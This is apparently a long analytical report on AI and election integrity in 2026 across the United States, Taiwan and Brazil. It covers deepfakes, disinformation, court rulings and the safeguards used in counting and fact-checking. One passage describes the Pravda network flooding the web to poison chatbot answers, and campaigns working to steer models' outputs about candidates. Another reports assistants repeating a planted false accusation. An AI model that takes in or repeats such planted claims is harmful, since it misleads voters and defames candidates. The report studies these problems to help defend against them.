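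Public broadcasting was never big enough to give the two sides a shared source of news. In July 2025 Congress cancelled $1.1 billion it had already approved for two years of public broadcasting. That came to about $1.60 per American per year, a tiny fraction of the Swiss licence fee. Republicans had long accused the national networks NPR and PBS of liberal bias, but most of the money would have gone to around 1,500 local radio and television stations through the Corporation for Public Broadcasting, which has since dissolved.

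NPR gets most of its income from non-federal sources and still reports on AI and elections. Small rural stations depended much more on federal money. The cut in federal funding probably changed little about how most Americans learn about a presidential candidate, but it could matter a lot where the public station was one of the last newsrooms covering the county government.

### A planted accusation in Texas

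James Talarico, a Democratic state representative and former teacher, was running for the Senate in Texas against the Republican attorney general, Ken Paxton. On 20 October, the day after early voting began, an X account posted a video of a young man who seemed to accuse Talarico of sexually assaulting him at school. The accusation was false. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, by a former director of the Foreign Malign Influence Center, reports that more than 850,000 people viewed the video in its first day, before X suspended the account. The network analysis company Graphika and other independent researchers linked the video to Storm-1516, the Russian group that had also smeared opposition politicians in Hungary.

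By the next morning, AI tools were spreading the story too. When NewsGuard asked whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse, Google's Gemini, Google's AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot all repeated the false claim. AI Overview, the summary above Google's search results, cited pages that didn't mention the accusation. An accusation did exist, so a good answer needed to explain that it came from one unverified account.

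Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student of Democratic Senate Nominee* (2026) describes how the fact-checking site reached the real former student by phone on 21 October. He said he wasn't the man in the video and that Talarico had been a great teacher who never harmed him. A detection tool also rated the footage as more than 99% likely to be AI-generated, but the former student's denial is much stronger evidence that the story was false.

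Storm-1516 had tried nearly the same thing in 2024 against Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice-president. According to the AI Incident Database, that video used an impersonator, though people first took it for a deepfake. AI may therefore have saved the group the cost of an actor in 2026 without making the lie more convincing. The chatbots' answers were the more important change, because a voter who would ignore an unknown account on X might believe an answer from Google.

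Chatbots had done well in NPR's test that August, but Huo tested them on falsehoods that fact-checkers had already debunked. A new accusation creates a "data void", a subject on which there is little or no reliable information. Lead Stories searched on 21 October and found no established news outlet reporting the claim. Newsrooms were right not to repeat an unverified accusation, but their silence left the AI tools with no reporting that contradicted it.

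People can also plant material to fill such gaps. Lawfare describes a March 2025 test in which ten chatbots repeated false claims from the pro-Kremlin Pravda network a third of the time. The network publishes tens of thousands of articles a week, mainly to influence search engines and AI models. It isn't clear whether Storm-1516 was targeting chatbots in Texas or reached them by luck.

Google and Microsoft had both announced election safeguards in September. Their tools could also warn users when they find few sources, as many search engines do, which would be an obvious improvement. X removed the original posts, but 95.5 WSB's *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026), an Associated Press report, found copies still online a week later, some with hundreds of shares. It also describes a similar video that used a former intern's name to attack Sherrod Brown,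 the Democratic Senate candidate in Ohio.

Talarico won, becoming the first Democrat elected to the Senate from Texas since 1988 (Cobler, 2026, *Talarico flips Texas Senate seat in historic Democratic breakthrough*). The video may still have lost him votes, but even if all 850,000 viewers had been Texans, they would have made up less than 5% of the state's registered voters. NewsGuard showed how the AI tools answered when asked, but only Google and Microsoft can know how many people asked them.

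### What researchers knew by late November

American campaigns used far more AI than the Russians did. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 33 AI-made or AI-enhanced ads by May. Its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) counted at least 164 by early September, with just under $80 million spent on them. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026), an explainer from China's state news agency, put the October count at 220 ads and more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 for the whole 2024 cycle.

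The growth is real, but the numbers are rough. They measure spending on ads that contain any AI material, and a campaign may pay millions to broadcast an ad that cost very little to make. The project finds ads through news reports, AI disclaimers and its own monitoring, so it misses some. Franz and Ridout (2026) note in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* that many AI ads carry no disclosure because state laws differ.

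These ads also frequently targeted Talarico. Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026) describes one from the Republican Party's Senate campaign committee in which an AI-generated Talarico recites inflammatory lines about white men. An outside group called Citizens for Sanity posted six more AI ads mocking him, according to PolitiFact.

*AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) reports that Republican strategists think campaigns are still learning to use the technology. Most of the AI ads favoured Republicans, who then lost heavily in the midterms, although the president's party usually loses ground in midterms anyway. In Hungary, the side that used AI ads most also lost.

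KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media* describes a Utah Valley University laboratory study that found no significant difference between the effects of real and synthetic videos. If fake ads work about as well as genuine ones, their failure is less surprising than it might seem, because genuine ads rarely have much effect in a Senate race.

*What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew Research Center survey in which 8% of American adults reported using a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. AI search summaries reach many more people. In a survey by the political consultants' association, cited by Xinhua, about two in five voters had received election details from one.

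Most people who ask AI about politics want facts, such as the election date, and seldom ask whom to vote for. That gives AI fewer chances to persuade them and makes accuracy more important. Kevin Greene of Princeton found that 92–95% of AI answers about when, where and how to vote, and who may do so, were mostly right, but the share was lower in Spanish. If each of the 8% had asked one such question, between four and six adults in every 1,000 would have received a wrong answer. That is more than the number of votes a persuasive chatbot would probably change in a presidential race, and a wrong deadline can prevent someone from voting.

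Chatbots are also bad at detecting fakes. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) summarises tests by the Brennan Center, a legal institute that works on voting. The chatbots consistently rejected election conspiracy theories, but most couldn't identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even material they had generated themselves. A voter who asked a chatbot whether the Talarico video was real might not have got a useful answer.

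Campaigns have also begun trying to influence AI models' answers. Run for Something, a left-wing group, has launched a service that tracks models' answers about candidates and recommends ways to change those answers, and a conservative organisation studies which sources the models cite. There is no good evidence yet on how well this works.

### Deepfake laws and the First Amendment

Sixteen states passed laws on AI in elections around the 2024 campaign, according to PolitiFact. The strictest have done badly in court.

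| Law | What it did | Ruling | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 2655 | Required large platforms to remove reported election deepfakes within 72 hours | Struck down in August 2025 | Federal law protects platforms from liability for users' posts |
| California AB 2839 | Banned "materially deceptive" AI content about elections and let anyone who received it sue | Struck down in August 2025 | First Amendment |
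| Hawaii Act 191 | Made it a crime to distribute deceptive media recklessly if it risked harming a candidate or changing votes | Struck down in January 2026 | First Amendment |

The leading case arose from a video that Christopher Kohls made and labelled a parody, in which an imitation of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a page by Kohls's lawyers, explains why the judge rejected California's AB 2839. The law restricted speech because of its content, so California had to pass strict scrutiny, which means showing that the law served a compelling interest and restricted no more speech than necessary. The judge accepted that honest elections matter but found that the state had chosen censorship even though fact-checking and counter-speech were available. The judge also found that a compulsory disclaimer would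 have ruined the joke and that the law was too vague for speakers to know what it prohibited.

The same judge ruled against AB 2655 for a different reason, relying on Section 230, the federal law that protects platforms, according to the Washington Examiner's *Court sides with Musk, X on California law restricting election-related AI deepfakes*. California has appealed, and Kohls's side filed its answer in March 2026.

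Hawaii's law punished people for creating a risk, so prosecutors didn't have to show that anyone had been deceived or any vote changed. Calvert (2026), in *Regulating Political Deepfakes*, welcomes the ruling against it as a victory for satire over an overly broad law.

None of these rulings binds the whole country, and all came from cases that satirists helped to bring. A law limited to realistic fakes that someone knowingly passes off as genuine would be easier to defend. Minnesota's ban survived an early challenge from Kohls and a state legislator, but only because the judge found that Kohls lacked standing and the legislator had waited too long to sue.

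States have more freedom to protect the voting process itself. In 2018 the Supreme Court wrote that they may prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures. Federal telephone rules can also apply to AI-generated calls. In January 2024 a political consultant sent New Hampshire voters a call that imitated Biden's voice and discouraged them from voting in the primary. The federal communications regulator fined him $6 million, but a jury later acquitted him of state charges.

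The European Union can fine the largest platforms if they don't assess and reduce risks to elections, and Brazil's electoral court can order them to remove false material during a campaign. A similar American order would require an official to decide which political statements are too false to publish, which the First Amendment makes very difficult. Congress could amend Section 230 or create a national election authority, but an ordinary law can't override the Constitution. Even a narrower bill against deceptive AI depictions of federal candidates was still in committee in May 2026, according to The Washington Times.

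A removal law might have made little difference to Talarico. X suspended the account after about a day, well within the 72 hours that California wanted to allow, but by then the video had reached a large audience. The weakness of the American system is that removal depended on X's own rules. If its owner had preferred to leave the video up, Texas would have had no quick way to make the company remove it. In 2019 Texas made it a crime to publish, within 30 days of an election, a deepfake video intended to harm a candidate, but such a law is of little use against people in Russia.

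### Will the damage show up in the vote?

For general elections, good evidence supports the forecast that AI will matter little because most Americans have already chosen a side. Lin and colleagues' chatbots moved Americans much less on the presidential race than they moved Canadians or Poles. In 2018 Joshua Kalla and David Broockman reviewed 49 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising and concluded that the best estimate of their persuasive effect in general elections was zero. The losing side in 2026 used AI ads heavily, which fits that conclusion but is only weak evidence for it.

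Party loyalty can still give way when voters have a strong reason to abandon a candidate. *James Talarico beats Ken Paxton in Texas Democratic breakthrough* (Radcliffe, 2026) reports that Talarico appealed to some moderate and college-educated Republicans who disliked Paxton's scandals. A convincing fake scandal could, in principle, have a similar effect.

The competing forecast is that the damage will fall on primaries, low-profile contests and public acceptance of election results. The Massachusetts experiment on psychedelic drugs suggested that voters are easier to persuade when no party label guides them, and Kalla and Broockman did find persuasive effects in primaries and ballot measures. Candidates from both parties already used AI in the 2026 Texas primaries.

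Campaigns would still have to reach these voters. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* uses a mayoral race to argue that viral AI videos may mainly attract online followers and donations, many from people who can't vote in the city. Voters are easier to persuade in an obscure contest, but they also have less reason to spend eight minutes discussing it with a chatbot.

The evidence on acceptance is harder to interpret. Stanford's Nathaniel Persily, in Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026), worries less about people falling for fakes than about politicians dismissing genuine recordings as AI. In an interview with Hendrix, *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (2026), Larry Norden of the Brennan Center links false claims, some supported by AI, to threats of violence against election officials. Such threats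 can weaken an election office even if no voter changes sides, because experienced staff may leave.

However, many Americans lost faith in the 2020 result without generative AI playing a part. In Pew surveys, only 21% of Trump's voters said that officials had run the 2020 election well, but 93% said the same of the 2024 election, which he won. That swing suggests that trust depends mostly on who wins and what the losing candidate tells supporters. Birenbaum reports that in Texas, Paxton congratulated Talarico in a brief concession speech. If he had claimed fraud instead, AI could have been used to make any number of videos supporting the claim.

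The first forecast therefore fits presidential and Senate races better, since AI is unlikely to change enough votes to decide one unless it is extremely close. The second is more plausible for primaries and local contests, although AI has not yet clearly decided a real election. AI most threatens public acceptance of a result when the result is close and a prominent loser wants to overturn it, because AI makes false evidence easy to produce when the loser's supporters are looking for it.

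### What a county election office can do

A local election office can publish correct dates and polling places in plain English and Spanish, where AI tools can find them. It can ask the main chatbots the questions voters are likely to ask and warn the public about wrong answers. It can let observers from both parties watch the count, keep paper ballots and check samples of them by hand. None of this requires an official to judge whether a video is AI-generated. When a fake concerns the office's own ballots, as in Bucks County, its staff are also best placed to expose it quickly.

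Local election officials can do very little about a fake like the one in Texas. A clerk has no special knowledge of whether a candidate mistreated a pupil, and an office that has to be neutral can't easily defend a candidate. It also can't order X to delete a post, make Google correct a summary or find out how many local voters saw the fake.

Many election offices would struggle even with the work they have the power to do. Isabel Linzer, a policy analyst whose research Bode and Groome describe, found a large communication gap between AI companies and election officials, many of whom lack the time or skills to use AI tools themselves. Each company could at least give election offices a direct contact who can correct a wrong deadline or polling place while people are still voting. No federal law covers AI in elections, so companies decide for themselves whether to provide this contact.

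## Taiwan: volunteer fact-checking and public vote counts under foreign pressure

Letting people watch the count is one of the few ways an American county office can respond to a fake about its own ballots. In Taiwan, anyone can walk into any polling station and watch the count. This openness may help explain why Taiwan fits the typology poorly. Its news media look about as weak as the American ones, but losing candidates usually concede within hours.

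Only 25% of Taiwanese trust the news, the same share as in the United States (Bruyas, 2026, *TVBS holds steady as Taiwan news trust falls to record low*). Most news channels are commercial and many take sides. Sanlih favours the governing Democratic Progressive Party (DPP), which wants to keep China at a distance. TVBS is usually closer to the main opposition party, the Kuomintang (KMT), which wants better relations with Beijing. The public broadcasters are small, and in 2025 opposition lawmakers froze a quarter of their budget for six months, according to the Reuters Institute. The label "polarized liberal", which Nechushtai coined for the United States, fits Taiwan about as well.

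China, which claims Taiwan as its territory, adds constant outside pressure. Both losing candidates still conceded on the night of the January 2024 presidential election. On 28 November 2026 Taiwan elected its mayors, county heads and thousands of lesser officials. Wu (2026) reports in *Taiwan's opposition keeps control of Taipei in local elections* that the DPP's candidate in Taipei, Puma Shen, phoned the winner to congratulate him. Beijing had imposed sanctions on Shen and was investigating him. Some of the other results were close enough to test the system much harder.

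### What China has done with AI

Taiwan's National Security Bureau counted more than 2.5 million pieces of disputed or false information from China in the first nine months of 2026, about 48% more than a year earlier, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan security agency flags rise in Chinese disinformation ahead of local elections* (2026). The count is a weak measure of influence because it includes material that is merely disputed, it depends on how hard the bureau looks, and AI has made each extra post almost free to produce.

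During the 2024 campaign, an e-book of accusations against the outgoing president, Tsai Ing-wen, appeared online, and AI-generated newsreaders presented its contents in videos. Tech Policy Press' *China's Disinformation Operations in Taiwan Are Changing With AI* reports that the Australian Strategic Policy Institute linked the videos to Spamouflage, a huge Chinese network of fake accounts, and found practically no engagement from real users. Doublethink Lab, a Taiwanese group that studies influence operations, found that fake accounts also used generative AI for spam and to vary their wording and posting times, according to Radio Free Asia's *Taiwan steps up AI defenses as China election interference fears grow* (2026). This variation makes the accounts harder to detect as a group, but it doesn't attract real users.

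In the summer of 2025, civic groups with the DPP's support tried to remove 31 KMT legislators through recall votes. OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Video of Tsai Ing-wen Used in Political Disinformation Campaign* (2025) reports that an AI-altered video falsely showing Tsai endorsing the recalls drew thousands of interactions, and it describes a Chinese link only as possible. All 31 legislators kept their seats, but this can't be attributed to the video because it isn't clear which side a fake endorsement would have helped.

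The best documented case, from November 2026, is reported in AsiaOne's *Taiwan tells Meta thousands of China-linked accounts seek to influence elections* (2026). Taiwanese officials gave Meta a list of nearly 2,700 suspicious accounts on Threads, its text-based network. One official said such accounts first posed as ordinary Taiwanese interested in topics like fortune-telling, then attacked the government and said they would give up voting. Meta removed the listed accounts but said that none had posted about the election and most had no followers. The official and Meta could both be right if officials found the accounts before they turned to politics. The accounts weren't well disguised, since 74% of the 2,400 that one report examined listed China as their location.

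Officials also told Meta about some 260 accounts that had spread more than 2,150 AI-generated videos, mostly against the DPP. The videos drew 2.35 million interactions, or about 1,100 each, far more than the newsreaders got in 2024. But that total doesn't distinguish Taiwanese voters from other fake accounts. Turnout was about 65%, higher than in the 2022 local elections, so any effort to keep people at home had no obvious effect.

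The evidence of AI targeting mainly concerns GoLaxy, a Chinese company. Taipei Times (2026) describes a university's finding that GoLaxy compiled dossiers on more than 2,000 American political figures and influencers, and that it used AI-generated accounts in Taiwan's 2024 election against candidates whom Beijing opposed. These accounts could reportedly hold conversations with their targets. GoLaxy denies building a bot network or doing any election work, according to Taipei Times (2025). If the finding is right, GoLaxy matters more than the newsreaders, because long replies to people's own arguments changed their minds in the chatbot experiments. But there is no public count of how many Taiwanese voters talked to such an account.

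Some of the rumours that help China begin in Taiwan. FPRI's *Inside China's Cognitive Warfare Playbook Against Taiwan* (2026) gives the example of a local rumour, exaggerated by media with links to Beijing, that the United States would take over Taiwan's chip industry and then abandon the island. Much of the false material in 2026 probably had nothing to do with China. By mid-November, police had taken up 251 cases of election disinformation, according to 中央社's *全國選舉假訊息共受理251件 直轄市長占14件* (2026). Of these, 78 concerned village chiefs, whom local rivals have more reason to smear than Beijing does, and only 14 concerned the mayors of the six biggest cities.

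### From a family chat to a fact-check

Taiwanese families share a lot of news in private groups on the messaging app LINE, where outsiders can't see it. Young people often find it awkward to contradict older relatives there, as Splice's *At Cofacts in Taiwan, volunteer editors and a time-saving chatbot race* describes. Cofacts, a service from the volunteer programmers' community g0v, gets around both problems. IJNet's *Taiwanese Cofacts fact-checks information on LINE* sets out the basic system:

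1. A user who doubts a message forwards it to the Cofacts chatbot on LINE.
2. The chatbot looks for the message in its database. If volunteers have already answered it, the user gets their reply at once.
3. If they haven't, the message joins the database, where any volunteer can write a reply.
4. Other volunteers can review that reply or add one that disagrees with it.
5. The chatbot sends the answer to the user, who can pass it on to the family group.

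Cofacts volunteers answer new requests much faster than professional fact-checkers and about as accurately, though they often reuse the professionals' work. The service is small for a national defence. In one month of 2023, just over 57,000 people (about one Taiwanese in 400) used its chatbot and over 500,000 visited its website, according to Code for All's *Democratizing Fact-Checking with Cofacts* (2023).

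Cofacts is efficient because many people receive the same text, so one reply can serve all of them. When an AI chatbot writes an argument for one person, nobody else will have answered it, and that person has little reason to forward it. Cofacts may become more useful in another way, because it publishes its data and AI companies can use the replies when their assistants answer Taiwanese users.

Professional organisations such as the Taiwan FactCheck Center and MyGoPen investigate more slowly. The Taiwan FactCheck Center published part of its analysis of AI videos from the presidential campaign five weeks after the vote, so that part could only be useful for the next election.

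### Official replies and warnings

Government departments try to be quicker. Audrey Tang, a former digital minister, promoted a rule of thumb that a ministry should answer a rumour within 20 minutes, in no more than 200 words and with two pictures. If the ministry knows the truth and people believe what it says, a fast reply fills the sort of gap that let Google's and Microsoft's tools repeat the accusation in Texas.

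Ten days before the 2026 vote, police warned the public about six common types of falsehood, including invented polls and rumours of vote-rigging, and said some might come as AI-made video. 張 (2026) reports in *選舉倒數10天！假訊息案件激增 刑事局公布6大常見選舉假訊息* that the police recommended Cofacts and the professional fact-checkers by name. They also reminded people that harmful falsehoods meant to sway an election carry up to five years in prison, or up to seven if the offender uses a deepfake of a candidate.

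The law on removing material is narrower. A candidate can ask police to examine a suspected deepfake and then demand that the platform take it down, but there is no such procedure for false text. By 3 December police had recorded 316 cases of election disinformation and found 21 deepfakes, 13 of them involving election law (林, 2026, *選舉期間警受理假訊息316案 移送188件、多集中FB與Threads*). The interior ministry now wants a removal procedure for other falsehoods. This would cover more disinformation, but officials would have to judge far more political speech.

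### Counting in public

Taiwan has no postal or electronic voting, and people vote on a single day. At four in the afternoon, the staff at each polling station end the voting and count the ballots in the same room. One of them takes a ballot from the box, holds it up so everyone can see the stamp, and reads out the choice. A colleague records each vote on a tally sheet on the wall as one stroke of the five-stroke character 正. Party observers and members of the public watch, and may film. The staff then post the station's result and report it to the election commission, which publishes the figures for every station.

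Somebody could still make a convincing AI video of a clerk cheating. But if they said it showed a particular polling station, people from both parties would have been in the room and could say whether it happened. A party can also add up its observers' figures and compare them with the official total.

The November elections produced several results that needed this protection. In Yunlin County the DPP's Liu Chien-kuo beat the KMT's Chang Chia-chun by 173 votes out of more than 350,000. In Hualien County the margin was 357. The runner-up can demand a recount if the gap is no more than 0.3% of the valid votes (陳, 2026, *4場選戰聲請驗票 雲林花蓮20天內重計*). The candidate has seven days to apply and pays a deposit of three Taiwan dollars (about ten US cents) per voter, and the court has 20 days to finish the recount. A DPP candidate who lost a town mayor's race by 27 votes applied under the same rule, so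 its use isn't limited to one party.

Judges began the Hualien recount on 4 December and scheduled Yunlin's for 7 December. They examine every ballot with representatives of both candidates, and a judge rules on any they dispute. Before the Yunlin recount began, court staff discovered some material was missing. They found two bags of unused ballots among the county council's papers, but two voter rolls and a third bag were still missing on 6 December, according to 愛傳媒's *雲林173票、花蓮357票差距陷驗票攻防 雲林明啟動、花蓮首日完成52處* (2026). The election commission thought staff had probably put the missing items in the wrong bags.

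KMT legislators also asked why the Yunlin count took over seven hours and why more than a hundred stations had changed their figures after confirming them (邱, 2026, *雲林縣重新驗票 國民黨團：呼籲司法單位客觀公正驗票還原選舉真相*). The KMT side faced rumours too. Yunlin's outgoing KMT county head went to the police over online claims that the county government was interfering in the recount. These doubts grew out of real clerical mistakes, without AI, but a fake video could exploit doubts like these.

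In Taichung the KMT's Johnny Chiang lost by more than two percentage points, too wide a margin for a recount. He asked the commission to explain why the two candidates had received identical totals at 13 stations, according to 愛傳媒's *13處投開票所票數竟相同！江啟臣質疑選務 何欣純喊話盧秀燕說明* (2026). The city's commission answered that party observers had watched every station and that the candidates had equal support there.

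Thirteen ties is slightly more than a rough calculation would predict, but not suspicious. Taipei had 1,790 stations, and Taichung, with more people, should have at least as many. If every margin from 100 votes for one candidate to 100 for the other were equally likely, about one station in 200 would have an exact tie, or about nine in Taichung. The commission publishes the real margins, so anyone can redo the calculation with them.

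### When officials decide what counts as a rumour

The counting rules were a better answer to the doubts than the response of the commission's chair, You Ying-lung. When asked about Yunlin, he said that any information without official confirmation was a rumour. But some of the reports were true, since court staff had found material missing. *選務爭議 民眾黨批游盈隆以「謠言」回應質疑：應公開紀錄、檢討制度* (周, 2026) reports that the Taiwan People's Party (TPP), a smaller opposition party, accused the commission of arrogance. The party said that in 2024 staff at some stations had broken counting rules or stopped people from filming, and that the commission had then filed complaints against more than 20 citizens, but prosecutors charged none of them.

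The TPP has its own reasons to attack the commission, but the criticism has merit. The DPP runs the government, and most of the Chinese videos that officials reported to Meta attacked the party, so even an accurate warning about them helps it. *Tackling doubt and distrust* (Chew, 2026) reports that when police were asked whether the election disinformation came from China, they said it was hard to tell. Volunteers and independent fact-checkers matter partly because opposition voters can believe them when ministers and the police are unconvincing.

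Experts whom Chew interviewed also object that election results are the wrong measure of damage. The false posts may be meant to make people tired, divided and doubtful of democracy, whoever wins. Taiwan's record-low trust in news fits that account, but trust has also fallen in countries that China mostly ignores. To separate the causes, researchers would have to follow the same people for years and know what they had seen online. Without such a study, nobody can say whether the pressure is slowly changing how Taiwanese people see their institutions or their own identity.

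### Threat, volunteers or an unpopular message

The simplest reason for China's poor results is that few Taiwanese want unification. In surveys by National Chengchi University, fewer than one in ten favour it, either soon or eventually. Most voters would therefore resist propaganda for unification even without fact-checkers. They are much more vulnerable to posts that call politicians corrupt, because many already believe it.

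A shared sense of threat is a less convincing explanation, because the parties don't share it. Campaigners in the 2025 recalls told voters that KMT legislators were too close to China, and none of those legislators lost their seats. The threat was also present in 2004, when the DPP's president won re-election by about 30,000 votes the day after being shot and slightly wounded. The KMT's candidate refused to concede and huge crowds protested for weeks, even though staff had counted those ballots in public too.

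Public counting doesn't force a loser to concede, but in 2004 it left paper ballots that judges could recount, and the result stood. The losing party, the KMT, won the presidency back four years later. Regular changes of power probably help as much as the procedure does, because losers have reason to expect another chance. In 2026 the DPP won Taichung and the KMT won Taipei under the same system, which makes a story about national fraud harder to believe.

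Citizens contribute to both defences, as volunteer fact-checkers at Cofacts and as observers of the vote count. Cofacts reaches too few people to explain a national result by itself. Witnesses, paper ballots and a quick recount are together the more plausible reason disputes end up in court instead of in the street.

### What a safer country could copy

None of the recount rules depends on having a hostile neighbour. A country could set the qualifying margin, the deadlines and a modest deposit before anyone knows which party will need them. Publishing results for every polling station costs little and lets outsiders check a claim like the one about Taichung.

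Taiwan's hand count is harder to copy in countries with long ballots. Taiwanese voters get a separate paper for each office, while an American ballot can cover dozens of contests. Even in Taiwan, holding several elections and referendums on one day contributed to papers ending up in the wrong bags. Officials can also use public counting to rebut only claims about the count. It would not have helped Romania's judges, who were dealing with a dispute about the campaign.

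Cofacts depends more on having volunteers than on facing a foreign adversary. Its users ask about health rumours and scams as well as politics, and groups abroad can study its open data and methods. It would be less useful in a country where people split their conversations among many apps.

The prison sentences are the riskiest part of Taiwan's approach for other countries to copy. Taiwan has independent courts, and prosecutors dropped the cases against the citizens who had questioned the 2024 count. A government that controlled its prosecutors could use the same law against anyone who reported a missing voter roll.

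## Brazil: an electoral court with power over platforms

Brazil gives most of the work of protecting an election to one institution, the Superior Electoral Court (TSE), while Taiwan divides it among volunteers, police, election officials and ordinary courts. The TSE runs national elections, writes the campaign rules, punishes people who break them and hears complaints about the result. It can also order a platform to remove a post quickly and fine the company if it doesn't. In October 2026 it oversaw a presidential election whose loser refused to accept the result.

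### Who sits on the court

The TSE has seven members. Three are Supreme Court justices, two are judges from the next-highest court, and two are lawyers whom the president of Brazil appoints from lists the Supreme Court draws up. Members serve two-year terms, renewable once, and a Supreme Court justice always presides. Brazil created its electoral courts in 1932 because local politicians had been rigging the elections they ran.

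Congress passes the election laws, but the TSE has until 5 March of each election year to issue detailed instructions, which include the AI rules. Before approving the latest ones, the judges held a public hearing and received 326 suggestions, according to the TSE's *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026). The TSE also hears the cases that arise from its rules. Anyone who thinks it has gone too far can turn to the Supreme Court, which supplies three of the TSE's seven judges.

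Brazilians vote on electronic machines that keep no paper ballots. Each machine prints its totals when voting ends, so parties can add up the figures as they do in Taiwan, but nobody can recount the votes by hand. A losing candidate has to trust the machines, and therefore the court in charge of them.

### A country that had already seen a result rejected

Jair Bolsonaro, the right-wing president from 2019 to 2022, attacked Brazil's electronic voting machines for years before narrowly losing to Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva. On 8 January 2023 thousands of his supporters stormed Congress, the Supreme Court and the presidential palace. That June the electoral court (TSE) voted 5–2 to bar Bolsonaro from office until 2030 over his false claims about the voting system. In 2025 the Supreme Court sentenced him to 27 years in prison for plotting a coup. His son Flávio, a senator, ran against Lula in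 2026.

Brazilians' trust in the news fell from 62% in 2015 to 42% in 2025 in the Reuters Institute's surveys, though it was still slightly above the average of the countries surveyed. Brazilians also share a lot of political material on WhatsApp, where the court has little reach. Its campaign rules exempt messages that people send privately or in restricted groups.

### The AI rules

TSE's *Resolução nº 23.732* (2024) introduced most of the AI rules before that year's municipal elections. The court added to them in March 2026.

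| | Since 2024 | Added for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Campaigns must disclose synthetic images, audio and video and name the technology | Platforms that sell political promotion must give advertisers a field for declaring AI use |
| Deepfakes | No synthetic audio or video that creates or alters a person's image or voice to help or harm a candidate, even with that person's consent | No new AI content showing candidates or public figures from 72 hours before the vote until 24 hours after it, even if labelled |
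| Campaign chatbots | Allowed with a label, but they can't pose as the candidate or another real person | No major change |
| General AI assistants | No specific rule | They can't recommend or rank candidates or favour one, even if the user asks |
| Platforms | Liable if they don't immediately remove certain content, including unlabelled synthetic material | Also liable for copies of posts that the court has already ordered removed |
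| Proof | No special rule for AI cases | A judge can require the publisher to prove that the content is lawful |
| Heaviest penalty | Loss of the candidacy or the office won | Unchanged |

The court can set a removal deadline shorter than 24 hours when a post repeats a falsehood about the voting process that the court has already ruled on. In October 2022, it gave platforms two hours to remove such falsehoods.

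The 72-hour ban deals with fakes that appear too late to rebut. *Resolução 23.755/2026 do TSE e a propaganda eleitoral na internet* (Boselli, Nóbrega and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Buenos Aires, where an AI-generated video released hours before a 2025 election showed former president Mauricio Macri falsely announcing that his party's candidate had withdrawn. A ban can't stop an anonymous user from posting such a video, but it means platforms and judges don't have to decide whether the video is deceptive.

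The rule on AI assistants goes furthest, and a similar American law would almost certainly violate the First Amendment. The Brazilian rule prohibits favouring a candidate "directly or indirectly", so it targets both open persuasion and covert steering. But Lin and colleagues found that chatbots persuade mainly with facts, and the rule doesn't explain when an accurate answer about a candidate's record counts as favouring the opponent. An assistant can avoid the problem by refusing to answer, but then the voter gets no information from it.

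Boselli and colleagues, who work for Brazilian civil society groups, welcome much of the resolution but object to several parts, including the burden of proof. A campaign could claim that a genuine recording is AI-made, and the person who posted it might be unable to prove otherwise. They also point out that platforms must act "immediately", but the resolution doesn't specify whether that means after someone posts the content, after the platform learns of it or after a judge issues an order. A cautious company might therefore remove lawful posts.

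### What is a deepfake?

When the 2026 campaign began, the judges had not settled whether to read the ban literally, so that it covers any synthetic voice or face, including an obvious cartoon of a candidate, or to limit it to video that looks authentic. *Deepfake e Inteligência Artificial generativa*, by Coura, Liz and Gomes, argued before the March changes that the rules treated similar material inconsistently, because generative AI can now create from scratch what a deepfake once needed a real video to produce. For instance, the labelling rule seems to allow a campaign to invent a voter with AI, but the deepfake ban seems to forbid it because the ban extends to fictional people.

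*TSE busca consenso sobre uso de IA e deepfake nas eleições* (Jornal de Brasília, 2026) reported on 11 August that the judges planned to discuss criteria for such cases in a closed meeting. The official campaign began on 16 August. On 1 September the judges were still considering the scope of the ban, and their decision could affect more than 50 cases, according to *TSE julga proibição de deepfakes* (Jornal de Brasília, 2026). Some cases involved videos that simulated an endorsement, and others polls that didn't exist.

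Campaigns therefore had to decide what to publish without knowing what was legal, even though a candidate could lose the election for breaking the ban. The court could have prevented this when it revised the rules in March, but it left the 2024 definition unchanged.

### What reached the judges

By 1 October 2026, three days before the first round, Brazil's electoral courts had received 9,571 cases about disinformation and digital campaigning, up from about 3,400 by the same point in 2022. Spagnuolo (2026), in *Processos sobre desinformação e propaganda digital triplicam nas eleições de 2026*, reports that their share of all cases rose from 4.1% to 11.4%. These percentages imply a total of roughly 84,000 cases in 2026 and 83,000 in 2022, so Brazilians took about as many election disputes to court in both years.

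Most of the 9,571 were about irregular online campaigning, including paid promotion, rather than AI. In an independent count, the research centre CEDIS-IDP and the legal database Jusbrasil found 403 rulings on deepfakes since 2020. Correio do Povo's *Decisões sobre deepfakes na Justiça Eleitoral crescem 356% em 2026* reports a 356% rise in such rulings in 2026, but their number depends on how often people sue and how broadly judges read the ban, as well as on how many deepfakes there are.

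The two presidential campaigns alone went to the TSE almost a thousand times, or about 14 times a day, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Lula e Flávio acionaram TSE quase mil vezes durante campanha, mostra levantamento* (2026). Litigation had become a campaign tactic, and a court encourages it by promising to have content removed quickly.

The court can issue orders quickly. From 15 August its deadlines run through weekends and holidays, and the TSE sends out urgent orders until midnight. Final rulings can take much longer. In May 2026, more than a year after Evandro Leitão took office as mayor of Fortaleza, the judges rejected his appeal over a fine for a deepfake in the 2024 campaign (TSE, 2026).

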